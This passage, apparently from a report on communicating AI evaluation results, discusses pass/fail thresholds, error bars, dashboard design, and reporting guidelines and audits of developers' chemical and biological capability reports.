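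These studies suggest that specialists may exaggerate the difference between results on either side of a threshold, while members of the public may barely respond to a mark, or may respond the same way to strong and weak ones. A company that puts a warning label on a system therefore can't assume that the label has reduced the harm.

### Grades

Some benchmarks use several grades instead of pass and fail. AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, tests chat systems with single messages about 12 kinds of hazard. It gives each system one of five grades based on the share of its replies that violate the benchmark's safety standard. "Excellent" requires a violation rate below 0.1%. The other four grades compare the system with a reference based on freely available models: "Very Good" means fewer than half as many violations as the reference, "Good" means 0.5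 to 1.5 times as many, "Fair" means up to 3 times as many, and "Poor" means more than 3 times as many.

A grade gives more information than a pass or fail mark, but a reader needs the definitions to use it. If the reference system violated the standard in 2% of replies, "Good" would cover rates from 1% to 3%. Two systems could then share a grade even if one had three times as many violations as the other, while systems at 0.99% and 1.01% would get different grades. Using five grades instead of pass or fail makes the jump at each boundary smaller but increases the number of boundaries from one to four.

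A system's grade also depends on the decision rule. The official test uses about 12,000 hidden prompts. A system with 11 violations would have an observed rate of 0.09%, just low enough for "Excellent" under simple acceptance, but the upper bound on its true rate would be 0.15%. To earn "Excellent" with a guard band, a system could have no more than six violations, even if the prompts were independent.

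### Capability thresholds

Several AI companies have thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Crossing one triggers stronger safeguards, so a low score on these evaluations counts as a pass. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability. The two cutoffs can differ, and scores between them are inconclusive. If a model can't answer questions that any competent attacker would have to answer, and the evaluators tried hard to bring out its abilities, that is good evidence that it lacks the capability. A high score on the same questions doesn't show that it has the capability, because an attack requires much more than answering questions.

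*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests human expert performance as a natural threshold for ruling out a risk. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. These results would not have ruled out the risk under the proposed threshold.

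The choice of test format can also hide a change. OpenAI's report on o3 gave the same score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor o1 on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, where each question had one correct option. In a harder format, which required selecting every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of the first result could easily have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1 in this area. Reed and colleagues also found that none of the three developers' reports they examined specified concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

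When a test cannot rule out a capability, the developer has to decide whether to count the result as a pass or a fail. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for weapons-related risk, though it had not established that the model had. Anthropic therefore counted an inconclusive result as a fail, which is an example of guarded acceptance.

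Even a cautious rule works only if the test can detect the capability. Correct results on models clearly below a threshold are little evidence that the test would detect a model above it. Checking this requires a model known to have the capability, which developers may not have. The risk of a wrong result is even greater if capabilities improve suddenly between tests.

Developers can reduce this risk by testing more often and by setting the threshold for action well below the dangerous level. That margin helps protect against a sudden jump between tests, but nobody knows how wide it needs to be.

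### The case for binary marks

Some statisticians would rather abandon thresholds. A contribution to the 2017 comment *Five ways to fix statistics* argues for treating the p-value as one piece of evidence among many, along with prior knowledge, data quality, and real-world costs and benefits. This is good advice for scientists, who can usually leave a question open until more evidence arrives, but the shop's manager has to decide whether the assistant will be on or off tomorrow morning. A decision between two options needs a threshold, and if the report leaves it out, the manager will set one privately.

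A fixed rule also makes it harder to rationalise a bad result. A team that has spent a year on a product can nearly always find a reason to accept 14 harmful replies: two were borderline, one prompt was unrealistic, or the competitor's assistant is worse. Each reason may be true, but the team would probably not have searched as hard for reasons to reject a result of 12. If the team wrote down the limit and the rule before the test, colleagues can see that it is asking for an exception.

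Marks are also quick to read, and few people will study a table of bounds for every product they use. For *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about AI labels, and they describe a trade-off between simplicity and complexity. Their interviewees had mixed preferences about whether developers or third parties should certify.

These arguments support using a fixed rule to decide, but they don't justify reporting only the mark. For the assistant with 14 harmful replies, the shop could report: "Inconclusive. Harm rate 0.7%, upper bound 1.09%, limit 1%; 2,000 English prompts, version 3.2; rule set on 1 March." If the manager launches anyway, the report can record who made the exception and why, while keeping the verdict as "inconclusive".

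## How should a results dashboard be designed?

The shop's manager will see scores, bounds and verdicts on one screen, and may misread a correct result if the screen presents it badly. Researchers have tested several design choices on people, using polls, product ratings, unemployment figures and an imaginary sport, so applying the findings to AI results takes some judgement.

### Error bars

An error bar is a line on a chart that marks a range around a value. It may cover one standard error on each side, a 95% confidence interval, or the spread of individual results. For the shop's 83%, a bar of one standard error runs from 79% to 87%, while the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%.

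In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), Belia, Fidler and colleagues asked researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine journals to adjust an online figure showing two averages with error bars until the averages were just far enough apart to differ significantly at the 5% level. Many of the 473 respondents had severe misconceptions about how error bars relate to significance, and did not properly distinguish confidence intervals from standard error bars. *Error Bars Considered Harmful* (Correll and Gleicher, 2014) cites this experiment as evidence that even experts can misjudge p-values by orders of magnitude.

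A dashboard's error bars need a label saying whether they show standard errors or 95% intervals, because the two can look identical but support different conclusions. Two independent averages with equal standard errors differ significantly when they are at least about 2.8 standard errors apart, which *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* rounds up to three. For a significant difference, standard-error bars must therefore have a clear space between them, while 95% intervals can overlap by more than a quarter of their length. When two bars just touch, the p-value is about 0.16 if they show standard errors, which is weak evidence of a difference, and about 0.006 if they show 95% intervals, which is strong evidence.

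Readers can't be relied on to guess what unlabelled error bars represent. In *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, 27% of students mentioned standard deviation when they discussed error bars, 6% standard error and 2% confidence intervals. Specialists often omit the label. Correll and Gleicher found unlabelled error bars in 22 of 46 data visualisation papers that displayed averages.

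*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) reports the same habits among AI developers. When their charts have error bars, the bars nearly always show one standard error, often without a clear label. Scale AI labels the bars on its leaderboard only as a "range". In one caption, Anthropic explains that the bars come from bootstrap sampling within problems but doesn't give a confidence level. In Arawjo's opening chart, GPT-5.5 looks like the clear winner because its bar doesn't touch any other. When he roughly doubles the bars to show 95% intervals, they overlap.

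Arawjo's advice to plot labelled 95% intervals is sound, but his example could lead readers to treat two systems as tied whenever their intervals overlap, which he concedes in a footnote would be wrong. *Confidence intervals for two sample means* suggests plotting an interval for the difference, possibly on its own, if readers mainly want to compare two systems. For the two assistants that got 830 and 870 of the same 1,000 questions right, the dashboard would show "4 points better (95% interval 2.1 to 5.9)" for the second assistant.

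### Bars, gradients and captions

Correll and Gleicher also tested whether a different graph format helps. In three online experiments, 240 participants each judged 36 graphs of polls, snowfall forecasts or expected fund payouts. Some saw the usual solid bar with an error bar at its tip. Others saw alternatives, including a gradient plot, in which a solid block covers the 95% interval and fades out beyond it, and a violin plot, which is widest at the likeliest values.

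In the first experiment, with 96 participants, a red dot marked a possible outcome above or below the average. Dots at equal distances above and below the average are equally likely, but people who saw bar charts thought the dots inside the bar were likelier. Participants also predicted whether the real outcome would be higher or lower than the dot. With bar charts, they chose the direction of the average in 83% of trials, compared with 87% to 89% with the other formats.

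In another experiment, 96 participants predicted which of two candidates would win an election, or answered an equivalent question about weather or investments. When the difference between the two options was not statistically significant, their confidence averaged 4.42 out of 7 with bar charts and 4.15 with the other formats. Correll and Gleicher admit that the practical effect of this small improvement is hard to determine. Fading edges had a larger benefit in the experiment on fictional drug trials described earlier, though its participants were researchers.

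Removing the error bar had a much larger effect. In an experiment with 48 participants, some saw a bar chart with error bars, and others saw the same chart with the margin of error only in the text below. People followed the average in 92% of trials with error bars and 62% without them. The group without error bars was also more confident. A chart of scores with "margin of error ± 8 points" in the caption is therefore a poor compromise. The result is weaker evidence about tables, where the score and its interval are both numbers and readers don't have to work out where the interval would fall on a chart.

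Arawjo proposes a version of the gradient plot for AI results. Correll and Gleicher calculated their fade from a distribution that suits large samples, which many AI tests don't have. Arawjo instead calculates 95%, 99% and 99.9% intervals by whatever method suits the data. The band is solid across the 95% interval, then fades to 20% opacity at the edge of the 99% interval and 2% at the edge of the 99.9% interval. With Wilson's method, the shop's band would be solid from 74% to 89%, faint by 71% and 91%, and almost invisible by 68% and 92%. Arawjo doesn't report testing this version with readers.

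Some readers may ignore uncertainty however a dashboard displays it. In *Statistically lay decision makers ignore error bars in two-point comparisons*, Scown, Bartlett and McCarley showed people without statistical training pairs of average product ratings and asked whether the products were rated differently or about the same. The size of the error bars did not affect their answers. Correll and Gleicher's participants did become less confident as the evidence weakened, perhaps because they had to rate their confidence every time. A manager glancing at a dashboard is more like Scown and colleagues' participants, so the dashboard should also state the conclusion in words, such as "too close to call".

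### The average and the single case

Even a reader who understands a confidence interval may draw the wrong conclusion from it, because it describes uncertainty about an average and gives little information about how much individual cases vary. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, measured this with an imaginary sport. Two players slide boulders across ice, and the longer slide wins 250 "Ice Dollars". A participant could rent a special boulder that slides 104 metres on average, against an equally skilled opponent whose standard boulder averages 100. Individual slides vary so much (standard deviation 15.3 metres) that the special boulder wins only 57% of the time.

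Some participants saw 95% intervals for the two averages, which reached about one metre on each side. Others saw ranges that contained 95% of individual slides, about 30 metres on each side. Of the 2,351 participants, Hofman and colleagues analysed the 1,743 who passed an attention check. When the captions matched the charts, the average answers were:

| | Saw intervals for the averages | Saw ranges of individual slides | Correct answer |
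|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning with the special boulder | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| Most they would pay to rent it, in Ice Dollars | 80 | 50 | 17.5, for someone neutral about risk |

The gap in the first row is 1.29 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. It shrank to 0.40 standard deviations when the caption described both kinds of range. In a second experiment, with 1,830 people in the analysis, Hofman and colleagues drew the intervals for the averages on an axis wide enough to fit individual slides. This lowered the average price from 88 to 70 Ice Dollars. The average price was 52 when the chart showed ranges of individual slides and 49 when it showed an animation of random slides.

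The shop's answers are only right or wrong, so the dashboard can't show a range of outcomes, but it can show counts for the same purpose. Of the 1,000 shared questions, only the better assistant was right on 70, only the other was right on 30, and the two did equally well on the remaining 900. A manager who saw only two narrow intervals on an axis from 80% to 90% might expect most customers to notice the difference, whereas the counts suggest that nine in ten would not.

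Hofman and colleagues studied people deciding for themselves, and they note that a policymaker may care more about the average across a large group. The manager may too, since four extra correct answers per 100 customers add up over a year. The dashboard should therefore show both the interval for the difference and the counts.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Companies may leave out intervals for fear of looking incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether this fear is justified in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. The unemployment text gave a figure of 1,484,000. One group saw only that number, another also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000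 to maximum 1,555,000"), and a third read that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

Across the four online experiments, trust changed by these amounts, in standard deviations, compared with giving no uncertainty:

| | Numerical range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

In their fifth experiment, van der Bles and colleagues surveyed 1,531 readers of a live article about unemployment on the BBC News website. Readers who saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but the researchers detected no loss of trust in the number or in the statisticians. In an experiment on migration figures, people's prior attitudes to migration affected how much they trusted the number, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

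The shop should therefore print "74% to 89%" rather than a warning that results may vary. Adding only the word "estimated" would help little, since participants in an online experiment who saw that word thought the number was as certain as those who saw the number alone did.

Halving or doubling the width of the range had no clear effect on how uncertain people thought the number was, perhaps because they had no way of knowing what counted as wide. A dashboard can provide that context by showing the required threshold. If a line at the required 80% cuts through an interval of 74% to 89%, the manager can see that the test was too small to show whether the requirement was met.

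These results are less reassuring for an AI developer that grades its own product, because the online experiments attributed most of the numbers to official sources. A dashboard also should not try to maximize trust, because a manager who relies less on the 83% after learning that it comes from 100 questions understands the result better.

### Choices that rest on judgement

Other design choices follow from the statistics or from ordinary experience. One example is the use of separate panels for quality and safety, because a combined score hides the separate results.

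A dashboard should show the count beside each percentage. "0% harmful" could mean none of five replies, where the upper bound on the true rate is 45%, or none of 5,000, where it is 0.06%. For rare harms, counts per 1,000 or 10,000 are easier to compare than small decimals, and a chart with an axis from 0% to 100% would make every rate below 1% look like zero.

Ranks need ranges. A system's best plausible rank is one more than the number of systems that did significantly better, and its worst is the total number of systems minus those that did significantly worse. Suppose five assistants each answer their own random set of 1,000 questions:

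| Assistant | Score | Rank by score | Rank range |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 88.0% | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Q | 86.5% | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| R | 85.5% | 3 | 1 to 4 |
| S | 83.0% | 4 | 3 to 4 |
| T | 78.0% | 5 | 5 |

A buyer who sees only the third column will probably choose P, though Q might be cheaper and the test results don't show which is better. The ranges come from testing each pair at the 5% significance level. A simple correction for ten comparisons widens Q's range to 1–4 and S's to 2–4.

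An untested risk should have a row the same size as a tested one, with "Not tested" in place of a score. A blank or a faint dash is too easy to overlook. The full coverage table can be one click away, but a serious gap should appear on the first screen.

Dashboards also need an "inconclusive" verdict, or someone will have to record an unclear result as a pass or a fail. An inconclusive entry should include what would settle the question. For example, if the assistant scored 83% on about 700 questions, the lower end of the interval would reach 80%.

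Verdicts should differ in wording and shape as well as colour. About one in twelve men of northern European descent has trouble telling some reds from greens, and printing in black and white removes the colours. Designers should also avoid bright green, because it encourages people to misread a pass as "safe".

Every screen should show the system's version and the test date, close enough to the scores that a screenshot will include them. It should also link to the questions, replies and grades. A manager who opens the 17 answers marked wrong may find that the grader made a mistake, or that three of the answers would have cost customers money. The dashboard should restrict access to successful attacks from a safety test.

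### Evaluation Cards and METR's chart

Evaluation Cards, the public database of AI results that Reuel and colleagues built, already follows some of these ideas. It was in beta in June 2026. Its pages arrange results in five levels:

1. A family of related benchmarks, such as the SWE-bench tests of software repair.
2. A composite that combines several benchmarks under one name (some benchmarks don't belong to one).
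3. A single benchmark.
4. A split, such as the algebra questions in a mathematics test.
5. A metric, such as accuracy.

A reader can click from a headline to the result behind it. Each warning applies to one metric for one model, so missing settings for one result don't cast doubt on every use of the benchmark. The warnings cover whether someone else could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether it can be compared with other results.

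Each page has two views of the same records. The default summary view is for policymakers and other non-specialists, and the research view adds technical detail. If a model's settings are missing, the research view lists the missing fields, while the summary has a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." A benchmark's page also has a short card covering what the test measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

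The principles in the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* require a cell to stay empty, rather than be filled with an estimate, if the developer published no score. When a developer and an outsider have both tested a model, their results stay side by side. Leaving a cell empty is more honest than guessing, but it doesn't show why the result is missing. The quickstart guide goes too far when it describes every undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made". The paper on Evaluation Cards recognises that an evaluator may simply not have recorded it.

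Reuel and colleagues chose not to give letter grades, pass marks or rankings of completeness, because they want to make reporting choices visible without enforcing a standard. However, a model's page has a badge such as "36%, 14 / 39 reported", which counts the scores documented well enough to rerun, and some readers will probably treat it as a grade.

The treatment of uncertainty is weaker. The summary view gives a model's score and rank, while the 95% interval appears only in the research view. Readers with the least statistical training therefore see exact ranks and no interval. The research view lists the interval next to the number of reported results, so the interval seems to describe how much those results differ, not how much the score would change with other questions.

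The comparability warning has a related flaw, which Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. The warning appears when two scores differ by more than 5%, regardless of how many questions the test has. Two different answers are enough to trigger it on a 30-question test. A three-point gap on a 10,000-question test would not trigger it, even though the gap would be far too large to attribute to chance.

The snapshot date on every page is a good feature because, without it, a reader might take differing figures for a mistake. The project's paper lists 635 benchmarks in 62 families, from 30 reporting organisations, while its guide, with a snapshot from the same month, lists 632 benchmarks in 57 families, from 31 organisations.

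Nobody has yet tested systematically whether people read Evaluation Cards correctly, though the project plans a usability study. The design draws on interviews with 12 people, whose feedback was generally positive. One called it better than the other ways of reviewing results, and another praised the time it saves, but people can like a page and still misread it.

METR's chart of time horizons was the only display Arawjo came across that used 95% intervals as its error bars. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. Readers can hover over a point to see the exact, labelled interval, but Arawjo found the bars so pale that they were almost imperceptible.

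A dashboard should show the uncertainty interval without requiring readers to hover over the chart, since hovering doesn't work in a screenshot. This matters most when a model is near the limit of the test. METR could not establish an upper bound for Claude Mythos 5 even with its hardest tasks, and an interval based on only a few sufficiently difficult tasks will be wide. If the chart shows a dark dot and a nearly invisible line, readers will remember the dot. A dashboard could instead draw the interval as a dark band and the estimate as a small mark, which would make the range the most prominent part of the chart.

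### The shop's page, rebuilt

Before redesigning the page, the shop's evaluators test the grader on 60 replies that people have judged harmful, and it flags 59. The upper bound on the harm rate is about 0.9% after allowing for the related prompts and for harmful replies that the grader might miss. The shop requires at least 80% correct answers and at most 1% harmful replies to adversarial prompts. A result passes only if its whole interval, or its bound, meets the limit.

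The last column below gives the main basis for each change.

| Element | Original page | New page | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | None | "Assistant version 1.4, tested 3 March, in English only. These results expire if the model, instructions or filters change." | Judgement |
| Layout | One list | A quality panel and a safety panel, with no total | Judgement |
| Quality score | "83 of 100 answers correct" | "83 of 100 answers correct (95% confidence interval 74% to 89%)" | Experiments on labels and trust |
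| Quality chart | None | A band that fades beyond 74% and 89%, with a line at the required 80% | Experiments for the band, judgement for the line |
| Quality verdict | ✅ | "◐ Inconclusive: true accuracy could be above or below 80%. A score of 83% on about 700 questions would be enough to pass." | Judgement |
| Wrong answers | None | "17 wrong answers: 3 could cost a customer money, 14 are minor. Read them." | Judgement |
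| Harmful replies | "0 harmful replies to 520 adversarial prompts" | "0 harmful replies to 520 adversarial prompts (95% upper bound about 0.9%)" | Statistics of zero results |
| Safety verdict | ✅ | "● Pass: below the 1% limit for single messages. Long conversations not tested." | Judgement |
| Needless refusals | None | "◐ Inconclusive: two markers disagreed on 11 of 30 replies." | Judgement |
| Privacy | None | "○ Not tested: could the assistant reveal one customer's details to another? The data protection officer will test this before launch." | Judgement |
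| Evidence | None | Links to the questions, replies and grades; only the security team can open the adversarial prompts | Judgement |

Only one of the two original ticks is still a pass, although the assistant is the same. The wider range of 74% to 92%, which also allows for errors from wording and grading, can go on the page behind the quality score because it leads to the same verdict.

The new page takes longer to read, and a manager in a hurry may look only at the symbols. Each of the three symbols therefore needs a written label beside it, and the privacy row should move to the top if the launch is close.

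The shop can also test the page before relying on it. The evaluators could show the old version to 20 colleagues and the new one to 20 others, then ask each of them whether the results show that the assistant meets the 80% requirement (no), how many harmful replies 10,000 similar attacks could produce (up to about 90), and whether anyone has checked if the assistant leaks customers' details (no). The test would take only an afternoon, but with groups this small it would reveal only large differences between the pages. If several people who saw the new page still think that someone has tested privacy, the evaluators need to redesign that row.

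## Do published reports meet the reporting guidelines?

No law requires the shop to print a confidence interval, so its new page depends on its evaluators' good will. The companies that develop the most capable models have several guidelines to follow and a few legal duties. Researchers have started to check what these companies and other evaluators publish.

### What the guidelines ask for

In January 2026 NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, and took comments on it until 31 March. The practices are voluntary and mainly for technical staff who run evaluations. They cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the news site Executive Gov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and not overgeneralising. For example, an evaluator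 could report that an assistant answered 83 of 100 test questions correctly, but would need to qualify a claim that it gives customers accurate answers.

In its comment to NIST, Princeton University objects that the draft concentrates on capabilities, although NIST's own risk framework treats validity and reliability as the basis of trustworthy AI. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to acknowledge readers without technical training, because evaluation results increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. This is a fair request, since an insurance underwriter probably won't work out a missing interval from the counts, as an engineer can.

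AI 800-2 covers only automated benchmarks. NIST has a separate draft on tests of uplift, which is how much better people perform a task when they can use a model than with ordinary tools such as web search. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and opened it for comment from November 2026 until 22 February 2027.

The post by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It also asks evaluators to disclose how far people checked an automated grader, and whether most models now score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. To show why intervals matter, it compares scores of 83 and 87 out of 100 and suggests that there may be no reason to think either model is better, because the intervals overlap. The conclusion is right in this case, since the p-value would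 be 0.125 even if the second model got everything right that the first did, plus four more. In general, though, checking whether intervals overlap is the wrong test.

That post is one of a series by members of an international network, abbreviated as NAAIMES. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AISI, 2026) lists the members as the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Japan and Kenya. The network's joint best practice document (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover the interpretation of results or attacks on a system's safeguards. The members have therefore agreed more on how to run a test than on what a reader may conclude from it.

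STREAM is much more specific. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and arrived at 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. The criteria fall under six headings:

- **Threat relevance:** what danger the test relates to, which results would rule a capability in or out, and an example question with an answer.
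- **Construction and grading:** the number of questions, the scoring method, and how well graders agreed with one another or with people.
- **Elicitation:** the model version, the safeguards that were active, and how the evaluators tried to bring out the model's abilities.
- **Performance:** typical and best scores, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
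- **Baseline:** how human experts did on the test, or another point of comparison.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would have overturned it, predictions for the near future, how long the developer allowed for studying the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them.

The last heading is unusual. If a developer discloses that it had only two days to interpret the results, readers have a reason for caution that error bars don't show. McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers write these reports on tight commercial schedules, which makes mistakes more likely.

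Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), companies that sign the safety and security chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. The report must explain why the company considers the risk acceptable, what safety margin it allowed, and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which are better evidence than examples the developer picked. Most people will never see these reports, because signatories publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

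### What the law requires

Signing the EU code is voluntary, but the code is one way to show compliance with the AI Act's mandatory duties for these models. The American laws are less detailed about evaluations.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model of this size, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

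New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Neither law prescribes a statistical format. A developer could publish "0 harmful replies to 520 prompts" without an upper bound and state nothing false.

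| Document | Status | What it covers | Uncertainty | Limits and claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2, draft | Voluntary | Automated benchmarks of language models | Confidence intervals or standard errors | Claims that don't overgeneralise |
| Canadian post | Voluntary | Evaluations of language models and systems in general | Confidence intervals for almost all evaluations | Context of use, limitations, conflicts of interest |
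| STREAM | Voluntary | Chemical and biological benchmarks | A measure of uncertainty and the number of runs | What would rule a capability in or out, or overturn the conclusion |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, linked to legal duties | Models with systemic risk | A safety margin that allows for it | Why the risk is acceptable, and when that would cease to hold |
| SB 53 | Law | Catastrophic risk from very large models | Nothing specific | Summary of assessments and results; nothing materially misleading |
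| RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Severe risks from very large models | Nothing specific | Published safety framework |

The guidelines also differ on secrecy. The Canadian post starts from maximum openness and lists exceptions, while the EU code starts from a confidential report. STREAM lets a developer get credit for a sensitive detail it withholds if an independent body has seen the detail and vouches for it.

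Most of STREAM's criteria apply to each evaluation that appears in a report, so a developer loses no marks under them for leaving out an embarrassing evaluation. A report could meet all of these criteria without mentioning an untested risk, a gap that NIST's MEASURE 1.1 addresses.

### Missing settings and lone sources

Reuel and colleagues carried out the largest audit of published results, using the database behind Evaluation Cards. The database contains 101,955 results from 30 organisations. For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, they checked whether the record included the basic settings needed to rerun the test: the temperature, the maximum answer length and, for agents, details such as the limits on each run.

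Of 50,461 combinations, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one of these settings. The maximum answer length, the setting behind GPT-5.4's false score of 0.3%, was missing from 95.6% of combinations, so readers could not spot a similar mistake in nearly any result in the database. For agents, the plan and limits of the run were always missing.

Developers reported fewer of the basic settings than outsiders did. Reuel and colleagues found 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark for which both the developer and someone else had reported a result. On average, the outsiders' records included 16.6% of the basic settings, compared with 0.0% for the developers' records.

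They also found that 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark had only one reporting party, so nobody else had checked the result. That party was usually an outsider, such as a leaderboard, rather than the developer. Only the developer had reported in 15.1% of cases for agent benchmarks, 12.5% for general benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

The audit found that scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of the pairs with several reporting parties, but in 94 of the 181 cases (51.9%) where several organisations had reported the same metric. The first figure is probably so much lower because the parties in most of the other pairs had used different metrics, so their scores could not be compared. The second figure is more relevant to whether another laboratory would get the same score, though the 181 cases are a tiny and unrepresentative part of the database.

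A missing field doesn't always mean that the evaluator withheld the information. If a developer gives the temperature in a footnote and whoever entered the score in the database didn't copy it, the field is still empty. The field may also be empty because some models don't let users set the temperature. Reuel and colleagues think the gaps come from public reporting itself and would appear on any platform with the same sources. For missing settings on this scale, they are probably mostly right, but the 0.0% for developers may be partly due to how their results reached the database.

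Their figure for benchmark documentation is less reliable. They looked for 28 items, such as a benchmark's purpose, intended uses and known limitations, and the median benchmark had 10.7% of them, or about three. However, the database takes much of this information from automatically generated cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median benchmark may therefore have a good paper that the software never processed. Two of the items, including a link to a plan registered before the test, were missing for every benchmark.

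The database also overrepresents English-language benchmarks and the largest models. Even reporting every setting would only make a test repeatable. A benchmark with a wrong answer key would still give the same wrong score on every run.

### Three reports on chemical and biological tests

Reed and colleagues examined fewer reports in much more depth, applying STREAM to the chemical and biological benchmarks in three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts independently scored each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. All three authors then met to settle disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment.

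Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so Reed and colleagues give their overall totals out of 23. At least one report fully satisfied eight criteria and at least one partly satisfied another eight. No report met the remaining seven. But no single test came close to the combined total of 16:

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
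| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 that applied |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could improve their reports a good deal just by copying one another. For example, all three used a version of the same virology test, but only Google labelled its confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. A reader needs both to judge whether a model has really overtaken the experts.

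In its report, OpenAI explained one change to a published test well and another poorly. It clearly stated that it had changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make the test "harder and more realistic". For the virology test, it mentioned that each question had a single correct option but didn't explain how that might affect the result. o3 and o1 appeared equally capable in that format. However, the test's creators didn't publish their recommendation to use the harder format until after the report came out.

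Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks, which is more than many developers do, but it didn't state which combination of results would have led to a different verdict. Its weakest reporting was on a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. The report described the subject but gave no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps. They can at least use the number of questions to calculate the uncertainty. For example, a model that answered 26 of the 33 correctly would have a 95% interval of 62% to 89%.

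The seven criteria that nobody met include example questions, full details of elicitation, and the evidence that would have changed the conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may worry that a sample question would help an attacker or end up in training data, and may want to protect commercially valuable elicitation methods. But a developer can black out the name of a virus, and publishing one question out of 33 would hardly spoil a test. Developers could also show their elicitation methods to an outside body, which could confirm that the evaluators tried hard enough.

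OpenAI already had "indicative thresholds" for internal use, so it could have published what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues accept the best objection, which is that developers weigh many kinds of evidence together and can't reduce the decision to a formula. They ask only for an indicative set of results that would have signalled a higher risk, which the developer could later revise. Without such a set, a reader can't tell whether any result would have led the developer to a different conclusion.

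The audit is limited because all three authors also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score the reports differently. The reports came out before STREAM, so the gaps don't show that any company ignored it. The selection probably makes the industry look better than it is, because Reed and colleagues chose reports with enough detail to assess, and some other companies had published no report for their main model.

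Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time. The study of social impacts described earlier found that they have become less detailed about bias and environmental impact. Both could be right, since a developer can write more about weapons and less about bias in the same report.

STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could run an easy, badly designed test, describe it perfectly and score full marks. McCaslin and colleagues compare this with cases in other industries, including Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests for its diesel cars. A reporting checklist alone would not have exposed that fraud, because the company could have entered false figures, but it would have given outsiders more details to test.

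### Missing measures of uncertainty

Two smaller audits looked at uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues took 22 studies of bias in hiring software from an existing survey and examined 28 sets of results in them. Of these sets, 21 (75%) contained only single figures, with no measure of how much they might vary. Only four included such a measure for every result. One of the others included a margin for some results, but the study didn't specify what kind.

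The 95% interval for 21 out of 28 is 57% to 87%, using the same methods as for the shop's score. That interval assumes a random sample, which this was not. The studies are also academic papers about hiring, so they are only indirect evidence about developers' reports. Still, the finding fits the much larger review by Bean and colleagues, in which few benchmark papers estimated uncertainty.

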